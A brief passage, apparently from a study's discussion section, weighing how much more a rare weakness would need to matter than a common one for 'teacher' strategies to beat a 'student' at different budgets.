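The table also counts every weakness equally. With the smallest budget, the teachers would be the better choice only if a rare weakness mattered about 40 times as much as a common one. With the middle budget, it would need to matter only about 1.25 times as much. If the rare strategies exposed no weaknesses, the teachers would not be better than the student at any budget.
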